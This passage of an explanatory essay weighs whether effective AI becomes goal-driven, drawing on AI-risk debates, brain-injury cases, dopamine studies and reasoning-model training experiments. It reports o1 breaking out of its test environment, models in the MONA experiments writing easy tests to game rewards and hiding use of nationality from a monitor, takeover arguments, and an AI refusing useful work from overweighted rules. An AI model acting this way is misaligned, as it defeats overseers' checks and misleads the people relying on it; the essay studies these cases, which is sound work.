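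Soares's description of AI as bad at long tasks is now out of date. *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of 19 software tasks that were each estimated to take a person more than eight hours. Such results make Christiano's question about when Soares would change his mind more urgent, but they don't settle it, because they measure only ability. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 doesn't settle it either, because some of the persistence was Alpöge's. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how he guided the search from a simpler setting, while Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

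Some evidence supports the part of Soares's claim that is nearly a tautology. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* found that AI agents' scores on a simple test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with their scores on SWE-Bench, a benchmark of programming tasks. But stronger models tend to do better on most tests, and an agent can adapt just as well when pursuing a goal its user chose.

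### Designs, and goals that software supplies

One commenter accepted Soares's claim for projects that the world keeps disrupting but doubted it for design. He suggested that an AI might design a rocket in one sweep. Human engineers would then study the design, perhaps build a prototype, discover what their specification had left out, and ask the AI again, so the engineers would be the ones who kept returning to the target. He thought Yudkowsky would answer that nobody designs a rocket in one sweep. A designer tries an idea, sees how it fails and tries another, which has the same structure as overcoming obstacles in the world.

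Reasoning models work through designs by trial and revision, which favours Yudkowsky's answer. But the obstacles they overcome this way are all problems with the design itself. A model could abandon fifty fuel pump designs before finding one that works, without dealing with a late delivery or a supervisor who wants to cancel the project. So Yudkowsky's answer supports the view that the model has an aim within its thinking, but leaves open whether it has any other aim.

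Soares had already explained why research can't be done by asking an AI for a complete plan and then carrying it out without the AI, though this might seem safer. Suppose a biologist will run twenty experiments in sequence, each with three possible results. A full plan would need a branch for each of about 3.5 billion sequences of results, and on many branches the planner would have to rethink the biology in response to findings nobody has made yet. It's far easier to keep the AI running and let it reason about the results that actually arrive. A commenter suggested avoiding the enormous plan by asking the AI only for the next action each time. Soares's earlier explanation covered this too, because if people can't understand why the AI recommends each action, they still depend on whatever chooses the actions.

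Another commenter described a language model inside software that keeps bringing it back to a goal. He compared the model to a short-sighted employee whose manager cares about the long term. The whole system reaches its goal despite obstacles, so it wants the goal in the behavioural sense. But people wrote the goal, understand why the system returns to it, and can read the model's intermediate reasoning. A defender of Soares agreed that this would be very safe but replied that it still counted as wanting, so by then they disagreed mainly about what to call "wanting".

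The commenter's own qualification matters more now than it did in 2023. He said the advantage would disappear if developers did a lot of reinforcement learning and most of the system's power came from that rather than from human-designed software. Developers of reasoning models have since moved in that direction. Another participant said that as problems get harder, it becomes more efficient to let the system deal with more of the obstacles itself, and that after enough such changes the whole system could be dangerous even if no neural network in it had goals of its own.

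In his later review of Soares's essay, Byrnes agreed that investors who want AI to pursue long projects on its own and people worried about AI who are glad that it doesn't are talking about the same property. He did not think this proved that disaster would follow. An AI might want to finish its project but want more strongly to act with integrity. Its desire to finish might be designed so that turning on its users never looked attractive. Or people could decide not to build AIs that pursue long projects alone, despite the money to be made from them.

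### Whether effective AI becomes driven

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book combines several of these arguments and again defines wanting by behaviour. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* ranks medical problems by how much drive they seem to require. An AI might cure Alzheimer's disease with good intuitions about drugs and little persistence. Cancer is more likely to need an AI that understands large parts of human biology, though they are not sure. They think curing ageing would take an AI that is dogged, strategic and goal-oriented. They argue that AIs will become more driven because companies will keep training them for harder problems. In *Aren’t AIs just tools?* they cite OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

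If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies argues that such an AI's behaviour in training leaves open what it would be driven towards. For example, an AI trained to paint a barn red might have come to like approving looks, bright colours, or many things at once. Another part of the online material offers an admitted guess that training will first give AIs many shallow impulses, rather like a squirrel's.

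Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that evolved creatures and computer programs have "goals" in very different senses. A creature's drives stay with it in every context and come with an impulse to preserve itself, whereas a program's targets are narrow and depend on context. A language model will stay idle forever if nobody asks it anything. That is true of the model alone, but a scaffold can keep prompting it all night without any person involved. The model's idleness between requests also reveals little about what it pursues while working.

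Carlsmith, who was about to take a job at Anthropic when he wrote his critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, separates two ways AIs might acquire long-term aims. The first is by accident. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with a huge mix of preferences will probably have at least one that nothing can fully satisfy, so it will always have some use for more matter and energy. Carlsmith doubts they have shown that AIs will have so many preferences. Even if AIs do, one open-ended preference gives an AI only some reason to take over the world. It may also object to the methods, or have a lot to lose if it fails. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume an AI so powerful that taking over would have almost no downside for it.

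Developers might also give AIs long-term aims on purpose, and Carlsmith takes this possibility more seriously. Companies will want AIs that pursue results over years, but he sees little commercial demand for an AI that cares about the entire future of the universe. He thinks companies mostly want an AI that follows instructions, some of which will be to pursue a distant result. If such an AI is told to make money over ten years, it chooses its steps by their results because the instruction requires it. If its owner tells it to stop in the third year, it has a new instruction and no remaining interest in the money, whereas an AI that valued the money itself would lose seven years of profit by stopping.

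Both sides accept that an AI must persist while working on a hard task. They disagree about whether training on many such tasks leaves it with lasting aims of its own or with a lasting readiness to take up whatever aim it is given. A good test would be to withdraw the instruction when the AI has nearly finished, in a situation unlike its training. If capable AIs dropped the work even when they could easily have completed it unnoticed, the book's claim that effectiveness makes AIs driven would look much weaker. If they carried on, Carlsmith's picture of instruction-following would be in doubt, at least for those AIs. Training that rewards only finished tasks gives an AI no practice at stopping early.

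Carlsmith does not think instruction-following makes the problem easy. An AI told to make money and forbidden to lie may find a way to mislead people that falls just outside its idea of lying. If the prohibition has too little weight, a valuable enough result will override it, but with too much weight the AI may refuse useful work because of a tiny chance of breaking the rule.

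## Evidence from human effort, curiosity and loss of initiative

Most of the systems in these arguments are imaginary, or are neural networks whose aims nobody can yet read directly. But a few people have lost nearly all initiative after damage to a small part of the brain, while keeping much of their ability to reason. Their doctors could observe what happens to thinking when the drive behind it disappears.

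### Patients who think when someone asks

In 1981 the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and colleagues described a patient who had become completely inactive after a wasp sting. The patient had no muscle weakness, felt no particular distress and reasoned surprisingly well, but had no spontaneous thoughts. A second patient, poisoned by carbon monoxide, was equally inactive but acted properly when told to. Laplane called the condition a loss of psychic self-activation, and other doctors call it auto-activation deficit or athymhormia. It usually follows damage on both sides of the brain to the basal ganglia, clusters of cells that form loops with the frontal cortex.

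*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* describes a 60-year-old university professor with athymhormia. He used to start work at three in the morning, and he had loved gardening, reading and good food. Within a few weeks he lost interest in all of it. He said he did things "just because I ought to", and he ate on principle, without appetite. He could still do some of his teaching as a routine, and he went to board meetings but never spoke up. He did not seem sad, bored or anxious. At the neurologist's office he would sit silent and motionless until the first question, which he answered briefly and appropriately. When the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about in the meantime, he always replied that he had been thinking of nothing. He remained like this throughout more than seven years of follow-up.

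A scan showed that tiny strokes had damaged the head of the caudate nucleus, part of the basal ganglia, on both sides. The professor's memory was intact, his concentration normal and his intellectual level high. He did badly on only one test, the Wisconsin card sorting test, in which a person sorts cards by a secret rule, such as colour or shape, and learns only whether each choice was right. After 50 attempts he had not found the first rule.

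Most ordinary tests set one task at a time, and the examiner decides what comes next. In card sorting, the person has to propose a rule, notice when it fails and try another, much as the mathematician does with her lemmas. The professor did poorly on card sorting even though each new card prompted him to respond, so his brain damage may have affected his control of thinking as well as his drive to think. A retired police officer with similar damage, who would go more than a day without food and never ask for any, also did somewhat badly on the test.

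In Marseille, Ali-Chérif and colleagues studied three more patients with carbon monoxide poisoning. One, a 19-year-old woman, sat down on a bench in her village square one morning to rest before going home. Her parents found her there after sunset. Another time she lay down under an umbrella on the beach and got badly sunburnt because she did not move to stay in the shade. Her doctors observed that such patients start nothing without a demand from outside and tend to stop once the stimulation ends. When the stimulation is strong enough, they carry out the activity correctly.

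These cases support part of each side's position. The professor could answer questions but sat with an empty mind, so that ability does not by itself produce long-running thought. Something else has to keep thought going, but for short periods another person can do that, so the drive need not belong to the thinker.

However, the neurologist's questions gave the professor something to think about as well as encouragement. When the neurologist asked only whether there was anything he would like to say, the professor had nothing to say. Researchers could test how much this matters by giving such a patient a hard problem and regular reminders to continue, but no hints about what to try, as scaffolds can do with language models. If the patient made progress, reminders alone might be enough. If not, the people who choose the questions have been doing part of the thinking.

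### How cleanly drive and ability separate

Drive and ability can recover at different rates. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* quotes a report on a 58-year-old travelling salesman who had two small strokes in the thalamus, part of the same loops. His memory and abstract reasoning were poor at first but recovered within a year, while his initiative did not. Each morning he stayed in bed until someone encouraged him to get dressed, then went back to bed or sat in an armchair all day.

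*Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes a patient who recovered in the opposite way. LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide, spent 15 days in a coma after a heroin overdose and woke up without any initiative. The worst damage was in the putamen, another part of the basal ganglia. Between 15 and 36 months after the overdose, his scores for emotional indifference and loss of drive improved by about 75%. He began to choose films to watch, went shopping regularly and said he was dreaming again. But he still depended on other people to plan anything complicated. On a test of naming the rules behind sorted cards, he got two right at 15 months and three at 36 months, while healthy people get about 14.

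LD regained much of his drive but not good control of his thinking, while the salesman regained much of his ability but not his drive. Long-running thought seems to need both. These cases suggest that persistence and skill at directing thought are not a single capacity, but the evidence comes from very few people. LD's injury was also widespread, with some damage outside the basal ganglia. Riveros and colleagues note that many earlier case reports lacked systematic tests or precise scans, and that researchers still don't know which structures are critical.

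Larger collections of cases confirm the loss of initiative but show that many patients do not develop it. *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia* reported abulia, a similar lack of initiative, in 28% of people with caudate damage and 10% of those with damage to the putamen and globus pallidus. In another series, 15 of 25 people with caudate strokes had abulia. Some patients do not respond properly even to outside prompting.

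Neurologists disagree about what these patients have lost. Laplane thought the basal ganglia activate the frontal cortex in a general way, and pointed to reduced frontal activity in his patients. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* argues that the basal ganglia turn the emotional value of things into action and thought. The police officer had normal frontal blood flow, but he ate dishes he used to dislike with the same apparent satisfaction as his old favourites. If Laplane is right, the patients lack a general activation that is not directed at any result, and a program that keeps a machine running might supply the equivalent. If the other account is right, they have lost something much closer to an outcome-seeking drive, because the results they expect no longer move them to act.

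People can also know what they want and still not act on it. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes patients with a related condition, adynamia, who often talk about their goals and plans but lack the drive to begin. Likewise, a language model's description of a goal in its chain of thought is weak evidence that the goal is driving its work.

### Effort and its expected payoff

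Healthy people also vary in how hard they think, and one influential theory holds that they adjust their effort to its expected payoff. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, define cognitive control as the mechanisms a person needs to pursue a goal despite distractions and habits. Their standard example is the Stroop task, in which a person sees a word such as GREEN in red ink and has to name the colour of the ink. Reading the word is automatic, so naming the colour takes control. The person has to settle which task to pursue and how much effort to give it. The theory rates each combination, which it calls a control signal, by its expected value:

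EVC(signal, state) = Σ Pr(outcome | signal, state) × Value(outcome) − Cost(signal)

For each possible control signal, the brain multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability given that signal and the present situation. It adds up the results, subtracts a penalty for effort and picks the signal with the highest total. This calculation is close to the value of computation, but the penalty includes the unpleasantness of concentrating. People will delay their goals, or even give up some reward, to avoid tasks that demand a lot of control.

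The value of an outcome is its immediate reward plus γ times the highest expected value available afterwards, where γ is a number between zero and one that determines how much the future counts. In the two-step conjecture example, answering immediately was worth 0.60, and taking both steps was worth 0.70 when later results counted in full. If γ is 0.95, taking both steps is worth about 0.62, so the solver still takes them, but if γ is 0.9, it is worth only 0.55, so the solver answers immediately. A small difference in patience can therefore determine whether someone begins a line of thought whose benefits come only later.

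*Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation* (Frömer, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tested the theory's predictions about effort. Before each Stroop word, a cue told participants whether they could win 10 cents or a dollar, and whether winning would depend on a fast, correct answer or on chance. The experimenters adjusted the odds so that the expected winnings were the same whether or not performance counted. In the first experiment, with 21 people, correct answers came about 10 milliseconds faster when the prize was larger and 15 milliseconds faster when performance counted. In the second, with 44 people, the differences were about 5 and 6 milliseconds. A third, with 35 people, used four prize sizes and four levels of how much performance counted, and found the same pattern. Participants did not become less accurate as they sped up.

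The comparison between skill and chance is the most informative part, because a habit of trying harder whenever a large prize appears would explain the effect of money but not why people tried harder when their effort could affect whether they won. Because the experimenters controlled the cues, these results are good evidence that the expected usefulness of effort changes how hard people try. But the effects on answers that took roughly 650 milliseconds were small, and every decision was over within seconds. The experimenters also supplied the task and the prize, so the results do not show where a person's goals come from over two weeks of unsupervised work.

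Shenhav and colleagues propose that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, estimates the value of control. They cite a study of patients who had surgery on this region. Before the operation, the patients completed a difficult trial of a Stroop-like task faster when it followed another difficult trial than when it followed an easy one. After the operation, they no longer did. The region's exact role is still disputed. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* disputes the evidence behind a claim that learning explains the region's activity better than control does. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex* describes the underlying computations as "still unclear". The behavioural evidence that effort follows expected payoff does not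 depend on the region's exact role.

### Dopamine and the willingness to think hard

Dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal one another, affects how much effort people and animals will make for a reward. *Neurochemical drivers of effort* (Periche-Tomas, Husain and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which rats could press a lever for food they liked or eat freely available plain chow. Rats with reduced dopamine signalling pressed less and ate more chow, although they could still tell the rewards apart and wanted food. They seemed to still prefer the better food but to be less willing to work for it.

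A patient called KD suggests that the same may happen in people. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes him as a formerly outgoing 41-year-old who had strokes in the globus pallidus on both sides of his brain. His IQ was normal and he was not depressed, but he lost his job, did not get round to claiming unemployment benefit, and spent most days waiting for his flatmates to come home and cook.

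Adam and colleagues measured how quickly KD moved his eyes to a target when a light turned green. Faster movements earned more money, but moving too early cost ten pence. People need about 200 milliseconds to start an eye movement, so they had to guess when the light would change to earn the big rewards. Healthy volunteers made early movements on 42% of trials and KD on 8%. An hour after a single dose of levodopa, which the body converts to dopamine, his rate rose from 14% to 43% over the session. A drug he took later, which acts directly on dopamine receptors, worked better, and he became less apathetic and more sociable.

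In a second task, only targets on one side earned money. The volunteers moved their eyes to that side slightly faster, in 206 milliseconds compared with 219, while KD took almost the same time for both sides (235 and 236 milliseconds). General sluggishness would not explain why money made no difference to his speed, so this finding favours the view that such patients have lost sensitivity to expected results. However, it comes from one man making very simple decisions, and similar treatment did nothing for LD, who took up to 750 milligrams of levodopa a day.

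In 2020 Andrew Westbrook and colleagues studied whether dopamine affects the choice to do demanding mental work. Inverse's *Ritalin study explains the relationship between dopamine and achieving goals* reports that 50 young adults did the N-back task, in which they had to say whether each item in a series matched the one a set number of places earlier. In experiments of this type, people choose between harder versions for more money and easier versions for less. The study used methylphenidate (Ritalin), which keeps released dopamine active for longer, and 400 milligrams of sulpiride, which blocks one kind of dopamine receptor. Both drugs made people more willing to do the demanding work. *Effects of dopamine D2/3 and opioid receptor antagonism* notes that the effect was strongest in those with less dopamine available. Periche-Tomas and colleagues explain that sulpiride probably blocked receptors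 that limit dopamine release. On their account, the added dopamine made people give more weight to the benefits of mental work relative to its drawbacks.

Willingness to think hard is different from success at it. *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning* (Westbrook, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025) reports a later double-blind experiment in which 100 people took methylphenidate, sulpiride and a placebo in separate sessions. They learned by trial and error which of three buttons to press for each picture. Compared with the placebo, methylphenidate raised the odds of a correct answer by about half. Sulpiride lowered them by about a quarter, although it had made people more willing to do hard mental work in an earlier experiment. On sulpiride, people's working memory held information less reliably, and they relied on it less.

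Placebo-controlled experiments like this one can show that a drug causes a change, which case reports usually cannot. But methylphenidate also affects noradrenaline, another chemical signal, so dopamine may not explain all of its effects. Animal results are also mixed. Periche-Tomas and colleagues describe a direct comparison in rodents, where reduced dopamine signalling made the animals less willing to make physical efforts but not mental ones. They suspect the difference comes from the tasks and brain regions involved, since mental effort may depend more on dopamine in the frontal cortex.

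### Curiosity

KD asked no questions in conversation, and the professor asked his neurologist none in seven years, though both could still answer other people's questions. This suggests that asking a question takes something more than the ability to answer it, and in healthy people curiosity may be part of that.

Junker (2025), in *How We Think*, draws on work by Marvin and Shohamy to argue that people find new information rewarding and that curiosity moves them to seek it. In the expected-value theory, information would then count as a valuable outcome even if it brought no money or praise. Like the outside rater for the one-step controller, a person's own curiosity could also add value to a step that has no immediate payoff. This may be why the mathematician works through strange examples. But strong curiosity, like a rater who rewards every step, could keep her from ever stopping to write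 up the proof.

Such curiosity is an aim within thinking, because an answer satisfies it. Curiosity does not seem to be the only possible source of persistence, since the professor still did some of his teaching out of duty. But he described that teaching as routine, and sustained research would be a much harder test of whether duty can replace curiosity.

### Thought that wanders towards goals

People also make progress on their goals when they are not trying to. Junker reviews studies in which about half of people's wandering thoughts concerned the future and around a quarter concerned their plans or goals. Participants' minds wandered to a future task more often after experimenters had got them to think about it. Researchers have also linked mind-wandering to better creative problem-solving, and mind-wandering about the future to a greater chance of carrying out plans. Much of this evidence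 relies on people's own reports of their thoughts, and the links alone do not establish that mind-wandering caused these benefits.

A simple rule may control part of this movement between thoughts. People asked to name as many animals as they can tend to name several pets, then several farm animals, then birds. They usually leave a group when new names start coming more slowly than their average over the whole task, and this timing is close to optimal. Junker argues that wandering thought searches memory in a similar way. The rule needs only a running estimate of progress and a standard to compare it with, so someone can drop a line of thought at the right time without predicting where another will lead. It suits naming animals because every name counts immediately, but it would be less reliable for the mathematician, who may see no progress for days before a lemma becomes useful.

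Philosophers disagree about whether anything guides mind-wandering. Zachary Irving holds that nothing does, because nothing pulls a person's attention back when it drifts. On his view, a goal can start a train of thought without steering it. Samuel Murray likewise thinks that wandering thought lacks the monitoring that keeps people on a task. Junker replies that the brain's control system keeps evaluating and regulating wandering thought without people noticing. In one of his examples, a woman idly thinking about dinner remembers that she needs groceries, then that she has to collect a parcel, and imagines a route that passes both the parcel shop and a supermarket. To build that route, she has to hold both errands in mind and fit them together. People with better working memory also let their minds wander less during demanding tasks and more during easy ones, which suggests some regulation.

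If Junker is right, productive wandering still serves goals, though the person isn't aware of being guided. Even on Irving's view, the thoughts occur partly because the person already has goals. So wandering thought is good evidence that people can think usefully without deliberately steering their thoughts, but weak evidence that they can do so without any aims.

Thoughts of the groceries also intruded on whatever else the person was doing. The mathematician's mind may likewise drift from her lemma to the permanent post she hopes for, because she brings aims from the rest of her life to the problem. Human brains evolved to keep people fed, safe and on good terms with others, and natural selection never favoured people who cared only about proofs. Human thought may therefore mix aims more because of that history than because hard problems require it, and a machine with a different history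 need not do the same.

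## Training experiments that reward results or single steps

A language model gets its habits, and any aims it has, from the text it first learned from and the training that followed. Developers can vary that training and compare the resulting models, which nobody can do with human evolution.

### Rewarding only the answer

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes an unusually pure case of outcome-based training. To make R1-Zero, the Chinese company DeepSeek took a language model that had only learned to continue text and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic. A program checked each final answer. The model earned equally weighted rewards for a correct answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places. Neither reward depended on how the model reasoned.

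The model made 16 attempts at each question, and the training procedure scored each attempt against the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose all 16 attempts follow the format and four are correct. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so rarer successes get more weight. The procedure makes everything in a successful attempt more likely, including any false starts, because the whole attempt gets a single score. Over many problems, the kinds of steps that appear more often in successful attempts become more common. Training can therefore strengthen a habit of rechecking even though nothing in the procedure identifies rechecking as useful.

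R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew steadily longer, although the reward did not favour length. DeepSeek also counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. Longer responses contain more of most words, so length may explain part of this increase. But the model did reconsider its work. In one example, it stopped halfway through an equation with nested square roots, wrote of an "aha moment" and started again. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside analysis, notes that such reconsideration often begins with "wait" or "alternatively".

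The model almost never wrote "wait" early in training and did so often only after about 8,000 of the 10,400 steps. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length, and both response length and accuracy jumped. Some of the apparent change in how the model thought may therefore have come from the higher limit.

### How much the model could already do

DeepSeek presents these behaviours as products of reinforcement learning. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *s1* that models can already reason because their earlier training text contained so much reasoning, and that further training only activates this ability. They trained an existing model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to imitate written reasoning on just 1,000 questions, without reinforcement learning. Its AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. Training instead on all 59,000 examples they had collected raised it only to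 53.3%, or one more problem solved out of 30.

Only about 54% of the 1,000 solutions were correct, so the model probably learned a way of working from them more than mathematics. That fits the view that the model already had the ability. But the examples came from a Gemini model built for long reasoning, and 1,000 examples picked at random produced a score of only 36.7%, so the content of the examples mattered. R1-Zero had no such examples, and rewarding correct answers was enough to bring out similar behaviour.

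Muennighoff and colleagues also took the most common answer from up to 64 attempts by the original Qwen model. These answers were less accurate than the retrained model's, so the training did more than make the model's usual answer more reliable. But a majority vote would miss a good line of reasoning that the original model produced only occasionally. A better test of whether training adds anything new would check whether the original model *ever* solves the problems that the trained one solves.

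If rechecking came from human writing, the model could have copied the habit without sharing the writers' aim of getting their answers right. Reinforcement learning would strengthen a copied habit and a real aim in the same way, so one would expect R1-Zero's scores in either case.

### A length limit that becomes a habit

In 2026, developers still usually train reasoning models by checking final answers, and they limit the length of each attempt to save money. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained three small models under such limits, then tested them with much higher ones. The table shows AIME accuracy for one model, Qwen3.5-4B, before and after training with a limit of about 8,000 tokens.

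| Token limit in the test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% |

The original model usually ran out of tokens when limited to 8,000 but made good use of 64,000. The trained model did much better at 8,000 but gained almost nothing from a higher limit. Across three training runs with the 8,000-token limit, the trained models averaged about 6,200 tokens per problem when allowed 64,000, compared with 27,300 for the original.

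During training, an attempt that hit the limit received no reward, even if it was close to a correct answer, so the training discouraged long thinking. When Zavidnyi and colleagues used easier problems, the model improved less at 8,000 tokens but kept more of its ability to benefit from extra tokens. When they made the model answer immediately upon reaching the limit, it could still benefit from more tokens, but most of its improvement at 8,000 tokens disappeared.

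This experiment comes close to testing what a model does when a once-useful habit stops helping. A solver that chose each step for its contribution to a correct answer would have kept working while its answer was uncertain and it still had room to continue. The trained models stopped early, much as a controller might keep following the rule "finish any lemma you start" after the stakes have changed. The models may have lacked information about the remaining room, but supplying it might not have helped, since such information has little effect on models that weren't trained with it.

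The result comes from small models and concerns only how long they chose to think. It does not show that they chose *what* to think about by habit. The habit did little harm on some other tasks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model trained with the 8,000-token limit wrote less than half as much as the original and scored only 2.2 percentage points lower at the largest limit.

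### Software that decides when to stop

Software can also control when a model stops thinking. A reasoning model ends its thinking by writing a special marker. Muennighoff and colleagues used a method called budget forcing, in which software either inserts this marker to make the model answer, or suppresses it and adds the word "Wait" to keep the model thinking. In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and tried to stop. After the software added "Wait", the model reread the question, counted again and found three.

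With budget forcing, the model's AIME score rose from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two problems out of 30. Its score on GPQA Diamond rose from 56.6% to 59.6%, and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 92.6% to 93.0%. In a separate comparison, Muennighoff and colleagues twice stopped the model from finishing and varied the word they added.

| Intervention | AIME | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
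|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Continue, no added word | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| Continue with "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| Continue with "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Continue with "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

"Wait" did best, but it beat "Hmm" by only one AIME problem. Neither word gives any information about the question, so both work like reminders without hints for a patient with athymhormia. They helped this model a little, but the benefit levelled off after about six reminders, and too many could send the model into repetitive loops. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that the model's score rose with the fourth "Wait" and fell with the fifth. It attributes most or all of the apparent relationship between thinking time and accuracy to the other half of the method, which cuts the model's thinking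 short.

Zavidnyi and colleagues added "Wait" up to four times to the reasoning of a model they had trained with a limit of about 4,000 tokens. With plenty of room to continue, the model's AIME accuracy did not change, and it gained 2.7 points on GPQA Diamond and 5.0 on a programming test. If the model had only learned to stop too soon, making it continue should have restored more of its lost performance. Training seems to have also changed how it reasoned.

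Forcing a model to stop sometimes helps far more. At a limit of 4,000 tokens, the original Qwen3.5-4B failed to finish about 96% of its answers on GPQA Diamond. When software that tracked only the token count ended the model's thinking there and asked for an answer, accuracy rose by 56.2 points. The model had often done enough work to answer correctly but had not stopped to do so.

Muennighoff and colleagues found that software kept their model within length limits every time, but instructions worked less well. The model could not reliably count tokens, so it often exceeded a limit stated in the prompt. When they asked it to use a certain number of steps instead, it wrote many short steps or a few long ones, and the total length hardly changed.

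For problems that take minutes, a model does not have to decide for itself when to stop, and a simple outside rule can sometimes decide better. The rule did not choose what to recheck, though. In the raspberry example, the software kept the model working, but going back to the question was the model's idea.

### Giving up too early or too late

A model can also think for a long time but use the time badly. One form of this is what researchers call underthinking, where a model keeps switching approaches before it has taken any of them far enough. A developer could discourage it by making words such as "alternatively" less likely for a while after the model starts an approach.

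Muennighoff and colleagues sampled answers repeatedly, kept only those below a certain length, and found that the shorter answers were more often correct. On one question, a short answer went straight to the right approach, while a longer one kept backtracking. They suspect that the model backtracks because it has already made a mistake. If so, the pattern is not a reason to stop the model from switching approaches, which would leave it stuck with the mistake. Adding "Alternatively", which invites a switch, did little harm in their tests. It scored the same as "Hmm" on two tests and 0.8 points lower on MATH500. This is weak evidence about underthinking, because the software added the word only when the model was about to finish, not while it was still developing an idea.

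The opposite failure may do more harm. Oh and Gobet cite work by Luo and colleagues showing that a model that starts with a poor approach seldom recovers, which lowers performance by nearly 20%. Most of Schoenfeld's students had the same problem before his course.

A rule that discourages switching approaches helps a model that abandons good ideas but harms one that sticks with bad ones, so no fixed preference about switching can correct both failures. Correcting both requires an estimate of whether the current approach is still worth pursuing. The model could make this estimate itself, or an evaluator could make it and reward the model for each good decision.

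### Rewarding each step for its promise

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) trains a model with the second kind of estimate. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed it to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward in a way its designers would not want. They focused on strategies that take several steps, each of which may look harmless. MONA uses the same idea as Christiano's approval-directed agents but applies it to how the model learns.

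Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to choose the action *a*<sub>*t*</sub> in situation *s*<sub>*t*</sub> that maximises

*r*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>) + E[ γ *r*(*s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*+1</sub>) + γ<sup>2</sup> *r*(*s*<sub>*t*+2</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*+2</sub>) + … ]

The first term is the immediate reward and the rest is the expected reward from later steps, where γ again determines how much the future counts. MONA removes the later rewards and adds a rating:

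*r*<sup>I</sup>(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>) + *r*<sup>A</sup>(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>)

Here *r*<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and *r*<sup>A</sup> is an evaluator's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The evaluator must make this estimate without seeing the action's outcome.

Suppose a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. If it writes thorough tests, it gets a reward of 0.9 for the tests and 0.5 for the program, which fails some of them. If it writes easy tests, it gets 0.8 for the tests and 1 for the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the total reward, so it favours easy tests (1.8 against 1.4). MONA trains the first step only on that step's reward, so it favours thorough tests (0.9 against 0.8). The model still gets a reward for passing the tests in the second step, but that reward no longer affects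 how it writes them.

In a blog post, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah explain that ordinary reinforcement learning finds early actions that lead to later reward, whether or not anyone understands why they do, while in MONA the evaluator must recognize in advance which actions are promising. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with a perfectly informed evaluator, MONA finds the best long-term strategy. If the evaluator instead rates actions by how well an expert would do after them, MONA does at least as well as the expert. Both proofs assume that someone can supply the ratings.

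### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the first two, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether a later reward could strengthen an earlier action.

The first environment was a version of the programming example. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a small programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. Another model judged whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write easy tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. It received a high reward but did badly on independent tests. With MONA, it received less reward but did much better on those tests, consistently across ten training runs.

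In the second environment, the model summarised an invented loan application and then decided whether to approve the loan using only its summary. The applicant's nationality predicted the correct decision every time, and the applicant's finances did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalised summaries that referred to nationality. Each decision earned 1 if it matched the data and −1 if it did not, so a model that used only the finances could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored well above 0.4 and hardly ever triggered the monitor. Its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality, so nationality had affected its decisions through differences in the summaries that the monitor missed. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference.

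In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still used nationality without openly mentioning it. They think it was already reluctant to discuss nationality before this training, and that this affected the strategies it tried. As in the dispute about R1-Zero, a model's existing tendencies influence what reward can strengthen.

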